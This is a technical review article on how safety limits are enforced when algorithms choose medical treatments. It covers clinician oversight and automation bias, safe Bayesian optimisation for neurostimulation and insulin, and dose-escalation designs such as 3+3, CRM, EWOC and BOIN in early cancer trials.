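Doctors have time to check a dose on a ward round, but part of the system's appeal is that it saves time. Doctors in the two Shanghai trials rated it 4.5 and 4.2 out of 5 for this. They presumably saved time by not working out the dose themselves, yet an independent calculation is the surest way to notice a wrong dose. Frequent prompts make careful checking even less likely. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computerised drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a doctor who has learned to click past prompts may also click past an important one. An insulin pump that required approval every five minutes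 would produce 288 prompts a day.

A clinician at the bedside has the advantage of information that the algorithm may lack, such as that the patient has barely eaten or that the family has decided against further treatment. But the clinician and the algorithm often rely on the same measurements. In Ying and colleagues' trial, both used the same finger-prick readings, so a faulty meter would have misled both. The patients also wore continuous sensors, but the researchers kept those readings out of treatment decisions so that they could measure the outcome.

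Clinicians may follow a wrong recommendation even when they have the information to judge it themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, which they could see throughout, alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence is called automation bias. The experiment took place outside normal clinical work, where mistakes could not hurt anyone, so the size of the effect may differ in hospital care.

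How well a clinician can judge an algorithm's recommendation depends on the disease. With insulin, a doctor can estimate the effect of a dose and see the result by evening. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that in sepsis, the effect of a treatment on an individual is largely unknowable. In that study, 24 intensive care clinicians considered AI recommendations for simulated patients. They often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which suggests that they scrutinized it. But when the right dose cannot be known, a clinician who changes the algorithm's recommendation may only be replacing one guess with another.

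Explanations are a popular remedy, but there is little evidence that they help. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for a set of sepsis cases, some of which came with the AI Clinician's suggested doses. The suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no further difference. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict whether they had been influenced.

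Advice can also sway a doctor who rejects it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians picked treatments from a grid, and the researchers sorted the choices into those that matched a plan the advice mentioned, those next to one on the grid, and all others. Logging choices only as "adopt" or "reject" would count a neighbouring choice as independent judgement, even if the doctor would have chosen something quite different without the advice.

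Doctors' trust in an algorithm can also grow with use. Before their trial, Wang and colleagues asked doctors to review 40 recommendations, then to repeat the review at least two weeks later. Adoption rose to 77.5% the second time, which the researchers attributed to growing trust. That trust may have been deserved, but if doctors check less carefully as they get used to an algorithm, they are most likely to miss a rare error after a long run of good advice, when they least expect one.

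Clinicians' approval and past practice are also not fully independent limits. A policy trained to imitate doctors will produce recommendations that doctors find familiar, so a mistake common to the profession can pass both. Together, the limits work best against strange recommendations, such as no treatment for a patient in shock. A hospital could measure how well approval catches plausible errors by inserting some into simulated cases, under a normal workload, and counting how many its clinicians reject.

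## Learning where the safe settings lie during treatment

Past practice helps little when the safe limit varies between patients. The current at which an implanted electrode causes pain depends on the electrode's position, and hospital records don't show that limit for someone who had the operation last week. A clinician can find it by raising the current in small steps, but only for a few of the possible combinations of contacts, currents and frequencies. Safe Bayesian optimisation can search more of them. It starts from settings already known to be safe and adds similar settings when the results leave enough margin for safety.

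A fixed cap on the current needs no such method. As *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out, an algorithm can check a known constraint before it tries anything. The difficulty arises when only measurements on the patient can reveal where the limit lies. The problem is then to

maximise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≥ *h*, for every setting *x* that the algorithm tries.

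Here *f* is the benefit, such as grip strength, *g* is a measure of safety, such as comfort on a scale from 0 to 10, and *h* is the lowest acceptable value of *g*, since higher values are better in this version. Many other optimisation methods allow violations during the search and require only the final answer to meet the constraint.

### Gaussian processes

Bayesian optimisation usually gets the predicted value *μ*(*x*) and the uncertainty *σ*(*x*) from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Before any measurements, it covers all curves of roughly a chosen smoothness. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it less likely. The curves that remain likely lie close together near the tested settings and spread apart further away. Their average at *x* is *μ*(*x*), and their spread is *σ*(*x*).

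A formula called the kernel states how much a result at one setting reveals about another. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² × exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2*λ*²),

where *s* is the uncertainty before any measurements and *λ* is the length scale, the distance over which results stay informative. After *n* readings at one setting *x*₀ with an average of *ȳ*, the predictions for any other setting are

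*μ*(*x*) = *m* + *k*(*x*, *x*₀) × (*ȳ* − *m*) / (*s*² + *r*²/*n*)

*σ*²(*x*) = *s*² − *k*(*x*, *x*₀)² / (*s*² + *r*²/*n*),

where *m* is the value expected beforehand and *r* is the typical error of one reading.

Suppose the model initially predicts a comfort rating of 5 at every current, give or take 2, with a length scale of 1 milliamp and a typical rating error of 1 point. The patient then gives five ratings at 2 milliamps that average 8. The last column of the table shows the prediction minus two standard deviations.

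| Current (mA) | Predicted comfort | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The uncertainty at 4 milliamps is still almost 2, so the ratings at 2 milliamps provide very little information about that setting. An ordinary optimiser might choose 4 milliamps because the uncertainty is high, but a safe optimiser has to reject it for the same reason.

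### How SafeOpt extends the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. In their version a single quantity measures both benefit and safety. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, which concerns robots, extends the method to separate constraints. Applied to comfort, each round has four steps:

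1. Calculate a lower bound *μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) and an upper bound *μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*) for every setting, and keep the tightest bounds from any round so far.
2. Add a new setting *x*′ to the safe set if some setting *x* already in it satisfies: lower bound at *x* − *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ *h*.
3. List the safe settings worth testing. Some might be the best treatment. Others, called expanders, could prove further settings safe if the result is good.
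4. Test the setting on that list with the widest gap between its bounds.

The constant *L* is the steepest slope the comfort curve is assumed to have. Suppose the limit is 5 and *L* is 4 points per milliamp. If the lower bound on comfort at 2 milliamps is 7, the margin is 2 points. Comfort cannot fall by more than 2 points within 2/4 = 0.5 milliamps, so the algorithm certifies every current up to 2.5 milliamps. But if the true slope is 8, comfort at 2.5 milliamps could be as low as 7 − 8 × 0.5 = 3. The algorithm would still class that current as safe, and the first test there could take the patient's comfort below the limit.

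When *L* is correct, the steps shrink as the algorithm approaches the limit. If tests at 2.5 milliamps produce a lower bound of 6.2, the next step is 1.2/4 = 0.3 milliamps.

Setting *L* too high is safe, but it rules out some acceptable settings. For example, a stimulator might change current in steps of 0.25 milliamps, for a patient whose comfort falls by only 1 point per milliamp. With *L* = 4, the algorithm certifies the next step only if its lower bound on comfort at the current step is at least 6. Even with perfect measurements, it would stop at the step where comfort is 5.75. It would never try the next three steps, although their comfort scores of 5.5, 5.25 and 5 are within the limit.

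SafeOpt also cannot move between two groups of settings that a patient tolerates if the settings in between are painful. If it starts in one group, it will never reach the other, even if the best treatment is there. It is therefore guaranteed only to find nearly the best of the settings it can reach safely from the start.

Expanders are necessary because the safe setting that looks best is often in the middle of the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tested the most promising safe setting. That rule sometimes got stuck because it didn't test mediocre settings at the edge that would have led to better ones. When treating a patient, SafeOpt therefore deliberately tests some settings near the limit that are unlikely to be the best treatment.

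### Expanding first, optimising second

In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separated the two tasks. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. Once that uncertainty is small enough, or after a set number of trials, it turns to benefit and picks the safe setting with the highest value of *μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*), now calculated for *f*.

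SafeOpt chooses its next test by comparing uncertainties, which makes little sense if one is in points of comfort and the other in newtons of grip. StageOpt doesn't compare them. Its first stage can also be quicker for the patient, because a clinician can ask only about comfort and leave the grip tests until later. The disadvantage is that the patient spends the whole first stage on settings chosen to learn about safety.

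In simulations with random curves on a grid of 625 settings, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner.

### The guarantee

For both algorithms, Sui and colleagues proved that if the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − *δ* every setting tried during a run meets the constraint. With *δ* = 0.05, at most one run in 20 would contain any violation, however many settings it tested.

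This guarantee has two limits. It does not depend on how bad a violation could be, so one painful setting and one seizure count the same. The probability also covers only random measurement error in a patient whose comfort curve fits the assumptions. If 10% of patients have curves steeper than *L*, *δ* does not include that 10%.

The guarantee depends on *β*, which sets how many standard deviations the lower bound lies below the prediction. For StageOpt, the proof uses

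*β* = *B* + *R*√(2(*γ* + 1 + ln(1/*δ*))).

*R* describes the size of the measurement noise, and *γ* grows with how much the tests so far could have revealed. *B* is an upper limit on how large and jagged the true curve can be, in a technical sense that depends on the kernel. Lowering *δ* from 5% to 1% has little effect, because it raises ln(1/*δ*) only from 3.0 to 4.6. *B* is harder to set, because clinicians have no practical way to know it for a patient's comfort curve.

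The formula in the original SafeOpt paper is far more cautious. With *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.05, it would put the lower bound more than 200 standard deviations below the prediction by the tenth test. No algorithm could expand its safe set under such a rule, so researchers replaced the proven value of *β* with a rule of thumb, usually 2, 3 or 4, and the theorem does not apply to the resulting programs. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found this substitution in every implementation they knew of.

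They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated curve with *β* = 2, starting from a random safe setting each time, and 2,862 runs (29%) broke the limit at least once. The test curve had a *B* of about 10, so the formula would have required a *β* above 10. The slope constant did not cause the violations, because they had set it 10% above the curve's true maximum slope. The 29% comes from one artificial curve and would be different for a patient, but it shows that an algorithm called SafeOpt can violate its safety limit in more than a quarter of runs. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports the same problem in control engineering.

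Using the proper *β* requires many more ratings. In the comfort example, five ratings at 2 milliamps produced a lower bound of 7 with *β* = 2. With *β* = 10, the same bound would take 100 ratings, and few patients would agree to give that many for a single current.

### Known smoothness

The safe set is only as reliable as the assumed slope, which cannot be measured safely in the patient. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the tests needed to estimate it must themselves be safe. A researcher can take the steepest slope seen in earlier patients and add a margin, but the slope may exceed even that if the next patient's electrode is closer to a sensitive nerve.

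Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for tingling that grows gradually with the current, but a poor one for a seizure, which may begin abruptly. The patient could rate comfort as 8 just below the current that triggers a seizure, and no lower bound on comfort would give any warning.

Because the slope is so hard to know, a popular version of SafeOpt leaves it out. Sui and colleagues describe this version in the StageOpt paper as an option for real applications. A setting counts as safe if its own lower bound meets the limit:

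*μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) ≥ *h*.

In the comfort example, this rule certifies currents up to about 2.6 milliamps with a length scale of 1 milliamp. If the researcher had chosen a length scale of 2 milliamps, the rule would certify currents up to about 3.2 from the same five ratings. The length scale has replaced the slope constant, so the assumption about smoothness remains but is harder to notice. A clinician can judge whether comfort might fall by 4 points per milliamp, but would find it much harder to say whether a length scale of 1 or 2 is right. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites safety violations that resulted from wrong kernel settings of this kind.

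Fiedler and colleagues went the other way and kept only the slope. Their algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to choose which setting to test, but not to decide whether it is safe. For that it needs *L* and a maximum measurement error *e*. A reading *y* at *x* certifies *x*′ if

*y* − *e* − *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ *h*.

With a reading of 8, an error of at most 1 and *L* = 4, this again certifies currents up to 0.5 milliamps away. The algorithm doesn't require *B* or *β*. In the researchers' simulations, it found better settings than the standard method on several types of curve. The weak point for a patient is *e*, because people's ratings have no obvious maximum error.

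### Well-behaved noise

The proofs assume that measurement errors average out to zero and that large errors are rare or impossible. A patient who understates pain out of politeness violates the first assumption, and collecting more ratings does not help because they are all wrong in the same direction.

Even well-behaved noise can be too large for an algorithm to find the best setting reliably. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* cites a study in which brain stimulation shortened reaction times by only 0.185 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 230 trials at each of two settings to detect a difference that small. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation did not consistently find the best setting when the effect was below 0.3 standard deviations. A modified kernel that avoids the edges of the permitted range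 worked for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

These simulations gave the optimiser the true safety boundary, so they tested only the search for benefit. If the safety signal were as noisy as the benefit signal, the lower bounds would stay loose for hundreds of trials and the safe set would hardly grow. A researcher under pressure to finish might then reduce *β*, which speeds up the search by weakening the protection.

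### An unchanging patient

Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes a patient's condition and response to stimulation stay the same. This is an odd assumption for rehabilitation, which aims to change both.

If the patient becomes more sensitive, the algorithm can keep treating settings as safe when they no longer are, because the safe set can only grow. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds from any round, so it continues to rely on a good result from the first week. Suppose the lower bound on comfort at 2.5 milliamps was 6 in week one, and the electrode then shifts so that true comfort falls to 4. The algorithm still classes 2.5 milliamps as safe, and a bad rating at that setting cannot lower the bound.

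The version without a slope constant can recalculate its whole safe set each round, so settings can drop out of it. But it gives a rating from week one the same weight as a rating from today, so many old good ratings will outweigh a few new bad ones. Discarding old results solves this but requires repeating tests. Another option is to add information about the patient's state to the model, such as the time since the last dose of medication, so that results from one state count for less in another. This also takes more tests, since the algorithm has to learn the limit in each state.

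### No carry-over between tests

SafeOpt treats each result as the effect of only the setting in use at the time. Whether this is true depends on how quickly the treatment acts and wears off. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, the experiment on rats' mental flexibility, the system changed the stimulation current 3.5 seconds into the pause between trials. The design relies on the previous current having little effect on the next reaction time.

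Psychiatric DBS is much slower. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, write that clinicians wait weeks between changes of setting and then rely on noisy self-reports. At two weeks per setting, a search over 15 settings would take 30 weeks. If settings were changed faster, their effects would overlap. The algorithm might then attribute low mood to a harmless setting when an earlier one had caused it, or classify a harmful setting as safe before its effect appeared. Nagrale and colleagues want to replace self-reports with an objective measure that responds within minutes. This would make it practical to search for settings that help, but the algorithm would still need two weeks to detect a side effect that takes that long to appear.

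### A safe place to start

With no measurements, the lower bound in the comfort example is 1 at every current, so the algorithm cannot certify any current as safe. It must be given a starting set of safe settings. More recent methods have not removed this requirement. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) does not need a slope constant, but its safety theorem still requires a non-empty starting set of safe settings.

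For drugs, a dose of zero seems the obvious safe choice, and *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) uses it for mealtime insulin. Zero is safe there because the constraint concerns only low glucose, but it would not be if the constraint also covered ketoacidosis. In adaptive DBS trials, a lower limit of zero brought back some patients' tremor.

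A previous clinical setting is often a better starting point, if the clinician tested it under the conditions in which the algorithm will run. The starting point also determines which settings the algorithm can find, because the set of settings it treats as safe grows outwards from there.

### Spinal stimulation in one patient over ten weeks

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, who had a 32-channel electrode for spinal stimulation. They aimed to improve the strength or control of the patient's grip. Over ten weeks, the patient completed 564 trials, each using one pattern of active contacts. The algorithm chose the patterns and learned their benefit from comparisons instead of scores. The researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

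StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region. From about trial 400, its patterns outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

If the trials were evenly spaced, trial 400 came in the seventh or eighth week. By then the patient had practised gripping hundreds of times, so part of the improvement may be due to training. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had retested the physicians' pattern late in the study, randomly interleaved with the algorithm's. The narrow range of amplitudes also protected the patient whatever StageOpt did, so some of the credit for the safety record belongs to the people who chose that range.

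### Automated DBS programming for tremor

*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system tested in 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. The system measured tremor with a smartwatch and changed the stimulation settings without an expert assessing each one. In one version, a clinician first defined the maximum safe amplitude. In the other, the system used safe Bayesian optimisation to find what the patient could tolerate.

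The search tested an average of 15.1 settings when a clinician supplied the limit and 17.7 when the algorithm had to learn it. That is a small increase if it saves a clinician's examination. The number of tests also became much less predictable, as the reported spread rose from 0.7 to 4.9 settings.

The best automated settings and each patient's established clinical settings were not significantly different in how well they suppressed tremor, but with only 15 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Tremor is also an unusually convenient target, because a watch can measure it and it responds quickly to stimulation. The watch cannot detect side effects such as tingling or slurred speech, so the algorithm needs another source of information about them.

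### A search through far more settings

SafeOpt becomes impractical when a treatment has many adjustable parts, because the number of possible settings becomes enormous and each test can certify only similar settings as safe. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 variables, and the safe set never grew beyond the starting points. They designed an algorithm called HdSafeBO for problems with many variables and tested it on a patient with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs).

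The patient had a 16-contact electrode array on the spinal cord. The goal was to activate each of eight leg muscles with as little effect as possible on the others. A neural network first compressed each combination of contacts and current into 16 numbers, so that settings producing similar electric fields had similar numbers. The search began with 132 trials of settings commonly used in therapy. The algorithm then chose the settings for 441 of another 504 trials over a month, and a therapist chose the rest. Each trial delivered stimulation for 800 milliseconds while sensors recorded muscle activity. The patient and the therapists then gave safety scores, which went back into the model.

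Control improved for seven of the eight muscles. Three of the algorithm's settings, or 0.7%, were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or physical damage.

HdSafeBO treats a setting as safe if the upper bound on its safety meets the limit, whereas SafeOpt requires the lower bound to meet it. Suppose a setting has a predicted comfort of 4 with an uncertainty of 1, and comfort must be at least 5. With *β* = 2, the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is 6. SafeOpt would exclude the setting, but HdSafeBO would allow it, even though it is more likely to be unsafe than safe according to the model.

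The formal guarantee is correspondingly weak. Wei and colleagues prove that each setting is safe with probability at least *α*, where *α* can be no greater than the chance that a normal variable lies more than *β* standard deviations above its mean. They set *β* to 2 in all their experiments, so the proof guarantees only that each setting has at least about a 2.3% chance of being safe.

Yet more than 99% of the settings were safe, so something else must have protected the patient. The researchers allowed only combinations of contacts consistent with clinical experience. The algorithm searched near the best safe setting found so far, and narrowed the search after repeated failures. It also had 132 results before its first choice, and therapists supervised every trial. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm may choose more unsafe settings on a completely unexplored problem. In their artificial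 problem, where there was no clinical experience to draw on, only 81% of the tested settings were safe.

The search was very safe when counted by setting, but its three unsafe ratings mean it failed SafeOpt's standard, under which a single violation counts against the whole run.

### Tests on rats

In animal experiments, researchers can deliberately exceed the limit to find out where it is. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) used stimulation that impaired rats' spatial memory above an amplitude that varied from rat to rat. The researchers built a simulation from a first group of animals and used it to choose the best configuration of their algorithm. They then tested both the algorithm and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety constraint, on new rats. The safe algorithm found a high amplitude that left memory intact, needed about as many tests as the ordinary method, and never went above the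 animal's own threshold.

This design resolves questions that the human studies leave open. The thresholds were known, so "safe" had a clear meaning, and the unconstrained method served as a comparison. The researchers also tuned the algorithm on different animals from those they tested. The study is limited because the algorithm adjusted only the amplitude, where the safe set has a single upper edge. The safe set for an electrode with 16 or 32 contacts has a much more complicated boundary.

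The original SafeOpt paper also used data from rats, but only recorded data. Sui and colleagues fitted a model to 351 spinal stimulations with 126 arrangements of electrodes, then ran SafeOpt and an ordinary optimiser on the model. A stimulus counted as safe if the leg muscles responded strongly enough. The ordinary optimiser quickly violated this limit, while SafeOpt very rarely did. The limit excludes weak responses, which the researchers regarded as bad for rehabilitation, but it would not stop a stimulus that was too strong.

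### Simulated insulin doses

Insulin dosing is a good test case because each meal is a new trial and a glucose sensor measures the benefit and the danger. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, simulated ten adults with type 1 diabetes who ate a series of identical meals. The first dose was 0.5 units, and the algorithm could choose any dose up to 20 units. It observed glucose for six hours after each meal, which reduces carry-over from one dose to the next.

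The method adds to the objective a penalty that grows without limit as the lower bound approaches the constraint. Unlike an ordinary side-effect penalty, it prevents the algorithm from choosing a setting at or beyond the bound. The algorithm found the best dose for each of the ten virtual patients within five meals. True glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, though the noisy sensor sometimes read lower.

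Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also tried a method that multiplies the expected benefit of a dose by its estimated probability of being safe. This method can choose a dose with a considerable risk if the expected benefit is large enough. On the same virtual patient, it selected doses that they say would have killed a real one.

The second simulation was more realistic, with three meals a day of varying size for three weeks. The algorithm learned separate limits for different meal sizes and starting glucose levels. Glucose fell slightly below 70 mg/dL five times, in two of the ten patients, and never below 54. Five lows in 630 meals is a good result, but they still broke the constraint that the algorithm was meant to enforce. Real patients would be harder to treat, because they exercise, fall ill and miscount carbohydrates.

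### Optimising for the worst patient

Another way to pursue safety is to choose the treatment whose worst result across patients is as good as possible. Liu (2026), in *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation*, tested this on simulated brains with epilepsy. A language model that had access to ideas from published research proposed settings, and a simulator scored each one on five virtual patients. The objective was

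maximise over *x* the minimum over patients *p* of *R*(*x*, *p*),

where *R* is higher when simulated seizure activity is lower.

The worst result improved by 39.8% when the program could alter the virtual brain's internal properties, such as how easily it produced seizures, but no stimulator can adjust those properties directly. The improvement was 1.7% when the program could only add stimulation at one brain region. In a separate group of 20 virtual patients, the chosen stimulation had no overall benefit, although 55% responded.

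A worst-case objective favours the setting whose worst-off patient does best, even if that patient falls below a safe limit. Suppose the lowest comfort score among patients is 3 under setting A and 4 under setting B. The objective favours B, but a safety constraint requiring a score of at least 5 would reject both. The worst result among five virtual patients may also be far better than the worst among 500 real ones. Liu states that the permitted range of stimulation in the simulation was chosen for convenience in the search and should not be read as a safe range for a device.

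### What "no unsafe setting was sampled" can show

The StageOpt study reported no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate of unsafe patterns would be unlikely to exceed about 0.5%, because a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one. But all the trials involved one person, one electrode and one set of assumptions about smoothness. If the slope constant happened to suit this patient, it suited all 564 trials, so they provide almost no evidence about safety in a patient with a steeper curve.

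The next patient's risk is the share of patients who would experience at least one violation of the safety limit. One patient without a violation is compatible with almost any value of that share. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulation, a faulty version of SafeOpt violated the limit in 29% of runs, so a single run would show no violation 71% of the time. A researcher who tested that version on one patient and saw no harm would most likely have been lucky.

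Testing more patients would soon reveal an algorithm that bad, because the chance of 15 patients in a row without a violation would be less than 1%. A study needs 14 patients, none with a violation, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 20% of patients would experience one. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 patients, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These figures assume that the patients studied resemble those who will later receive the treatment.

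The absence of harm is also weak evidence that an algorithm is safe if clinicians had already restricted the search to harmless settings, because a program that picked at random would have done equally well. Researchers could check this by reporting how many of the permitted settings the model still classed as unsafe at the end, and how close the tests came to the safety limit. A comparison with random choice or an unconstrained optimiser, as in the rat study, would be more convincing, but in patients it would be acceptable only where the worst possible result is mild and brief.

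Finally, the count includes only the harms that somebody looked for. An 800-millisecond test can reveal a painful jolt or a large leg movement, but not discomfort that begins after an hour. A patient sent home with the best setting from such a search will receive it for much longer than any trial lasted, so the clinician still has to check that it remains tolerable.

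## Accepting a stated probability of harm in dose-finding and personal dosing

Early cancer trials deliberately look for a dose that harms about three patients in ten, a rate that would count as a failure for a spinal stimulator searching for a good setting. Chemotherapy damages healthy cells as well as tumours, and oncologists have traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better. Investigators therefore decide in advance what share of patients may have a severe side effect, and search for the dose that produces that share.

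### Toxicity targets and the 3+3 rule

Each trial defines its own dose-limiting toxicities, usually side effects of grade 3 or above on a standard five-grade scale on which grade 5 is death. If *π*(*x*) is the probability of such a toxicity at dose *x*, the maximum tolerated dose is the one at which

*π*(*x*) = *θ*.

According to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019), the target probability of harm, *θ*, is usually between 20% and 35%, though some trials have set it as high as 40%. The choice depends on how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist and which side effects count as harm.

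Most trials never state a target. They follow the 3+3 rule, which gives a dose to three patients and then proceeds as follows:

- if none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next higher dose;
- if one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a toxicity;
- if two or more do, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

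The probability of moving up from a dose with toxicity rate *π* is therefore (1 − *π*)³ + 3*π*(1 − *π*)⁵. The trial moves up 91% of the time when the true rate is 10%, 49% of the time when it is 30%, and 17% of the time when it is 50%. Six patients are too few to distinguish a tolerable dose from a harmful one, and the rule ignores what happened at the other doses.

### The continual reassessment method

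The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, fits one curve to the results from all doses. Before the trial, clinicians guess the toxicity rate at each dose, and these guesses *p*ᵢ are called the skeleton. A common version of the model is

*π*ᵢ = *p*ᵢᵃ,

where the exponent *a* is a positive number that the trial has to estimate. If *a* is 1, the guesses were right. A larger *a* means that the drug is safer than expected at every dose, and a smaller one means that it is more toxic. After each group of patients, the program updates the probability of every value of *a*:

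new probability of *a* ∝ old probability of *a* × *π* for each patient with a toxicity × (1 − *π*) for each patient without one.

The next patients get the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to *θ*. The table shows how the estimates change for one skeleton with five doses.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton (*a* = 1) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% | 50% |
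| Safer than expected (*a* = 1.6) | 1% | 3% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| More toxic than expected (*a* = 0.7) | 12% | 20% | 27% | 46% | 62% |

With a target of 33%, the method would choose dose 4 at first, then dose 5 if the drug proved safer or dose 3 if it proved more toxic.

Because a single number moves the whole curve, good results at a low dose also lower the estimated risk at doses that nobody has taken. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial that used this skeleton with a slightly different curve. The first three patients took 0.5 milligrams per square metre a day without a dose-limiting toxicity, and the model then recommended the top dose of 6 milligrams, twelve times as much. The investigators refused and gave 3 milligrams, and one of the next three patients had a toxicity. The dose finally chosen was 5 milligrams, which caused toxicities in 4 of 12 patients. Its final estimated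 risk was 36%, slightly above the 33% target, because the rule picks the dose with the estimate closest to the target, even if that estimate is above it.

Investigators now usually prevent the method from skipping untested doses, and often start below their best guess of the target dose. Some also forbid any increase immediately after a patient has a toxic reaction. A more cautious rule picks the dose whose estimated risk of toxicity is closest to the target without exceeding it, but it may take longer to reach a useful dose.

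The estimate also depends on what people count as a toxicity. In a trial of rViscumin, a plant protein tested against solid tumours, the target toxicity rate was 20%. The eleventh patient had severe weakness, which was counted as a dose-limiting toxicity. Fifteen patients later, the safety committee reclassified it because it had resolved the same day. With the revised estimates, the committee raised the dose for the next patient, although the previous patient had had a liver toxicity. The trial ended after 37 patients, three of whom had toxicities. The chosen dose had an estimated toxicity rate of 16%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 44%, so the true rate could have been twice the target.

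### Escalation with overdose control

Escalation with overdose control places a cap on the probability of giving too much. *GUIP1*, which describes software for these trials, gives the condition as

*P*(maximum tolerated dose ≤ *x* | data so far) ≤ *α*.

The next patient gets the highest dose *x* that keeps the estimated probability of an overdose within a cap *α*. The cap is often 0.25, as in a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib described in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*.

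The model behind the rule has two parameters. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* gives the original version, in which the log-odds of toxicity rise in a straight line with dose, *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*. The maximum tolerated dose is then

*γ* = (logit *θ* − *β*₀) / *β*₁.

*β*₀ and *β*₁ are never known exactly, so *γ* has a range of plausible values. Suppose the data give a 25% probability that *γ* is below 40 milligrams and a 50% probability that it is below 60. A design that used the median would give 60 milligrams, but the 25% cap allows only 40. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the permitted dose approaches *γ*.

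In such a trial, the 25% caps the probability that the investigators have chosen too high a dose, while the 30% is the share of patients who will have a toxicity at the maximum tolerated dose even if the investigators identify it correctly. The cap makes escalation toward the maximum tolerated dose more cautious, but it does not lower the toxicity rate at that dose.

Some trials raise the cap as they proceed, on the grounds that more is known by then. Wheeler (2016) showed in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* that this can raise the dose immediately after a patient has been harmed, which cannot happen with a fixed cap. In the paper's example, a toxicity at 40 milligrams shifts the plausible range for *γ* downwards, but if the cap rises from 0.25 to 0.35 at the same time, the highest permitted dose may still be above 40 milligrams.

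### The Bayesian optimal interval design

Many clinicians distrust a model that they cannot check by hand. The Bayesian optimal interval design, known as BOIN, does the calculation before the trial and leaves the clinicians with two numbers. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the formulas. The investigators choose a target *φ*, a rate *φ*₁ that would mean the dose is too low and a rate *φ*₂ that would mean it is too high. By default these are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. The boundaries are

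*λ*ₑ = log[(1 − *φ*₁)/(1 − *φ*)] / log[*φ*(1 − *φ*₁)/(*φ*₁(1 − *φ*))]

*λ*d = log[(1 − *φ*)/(1 − *φ*₂)] / log[*φ*₂(1 − *φ*)/(*φ*(1 − *φ*₂))].

For a target toxicity rate of 30%, *φ*₁ is 0.18 and *φ*₂ is 0.42, which gives *λ*ₑ = 0.236 and *λ*d = 0.359. The trial raises the dose if the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is 0.236 or less, lowers it if the rate is 0.359 or more, and otherwise keeps it the same. These boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision if the true rate is equally likely to be 18%, 30% or 42%.

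Here is an invented trial with three patients in each cohort.

| Cohort | Dose | Toxicities in cohort | Total at this dose | Rate | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Up |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 | Stay |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0.167 | Up |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | Down |
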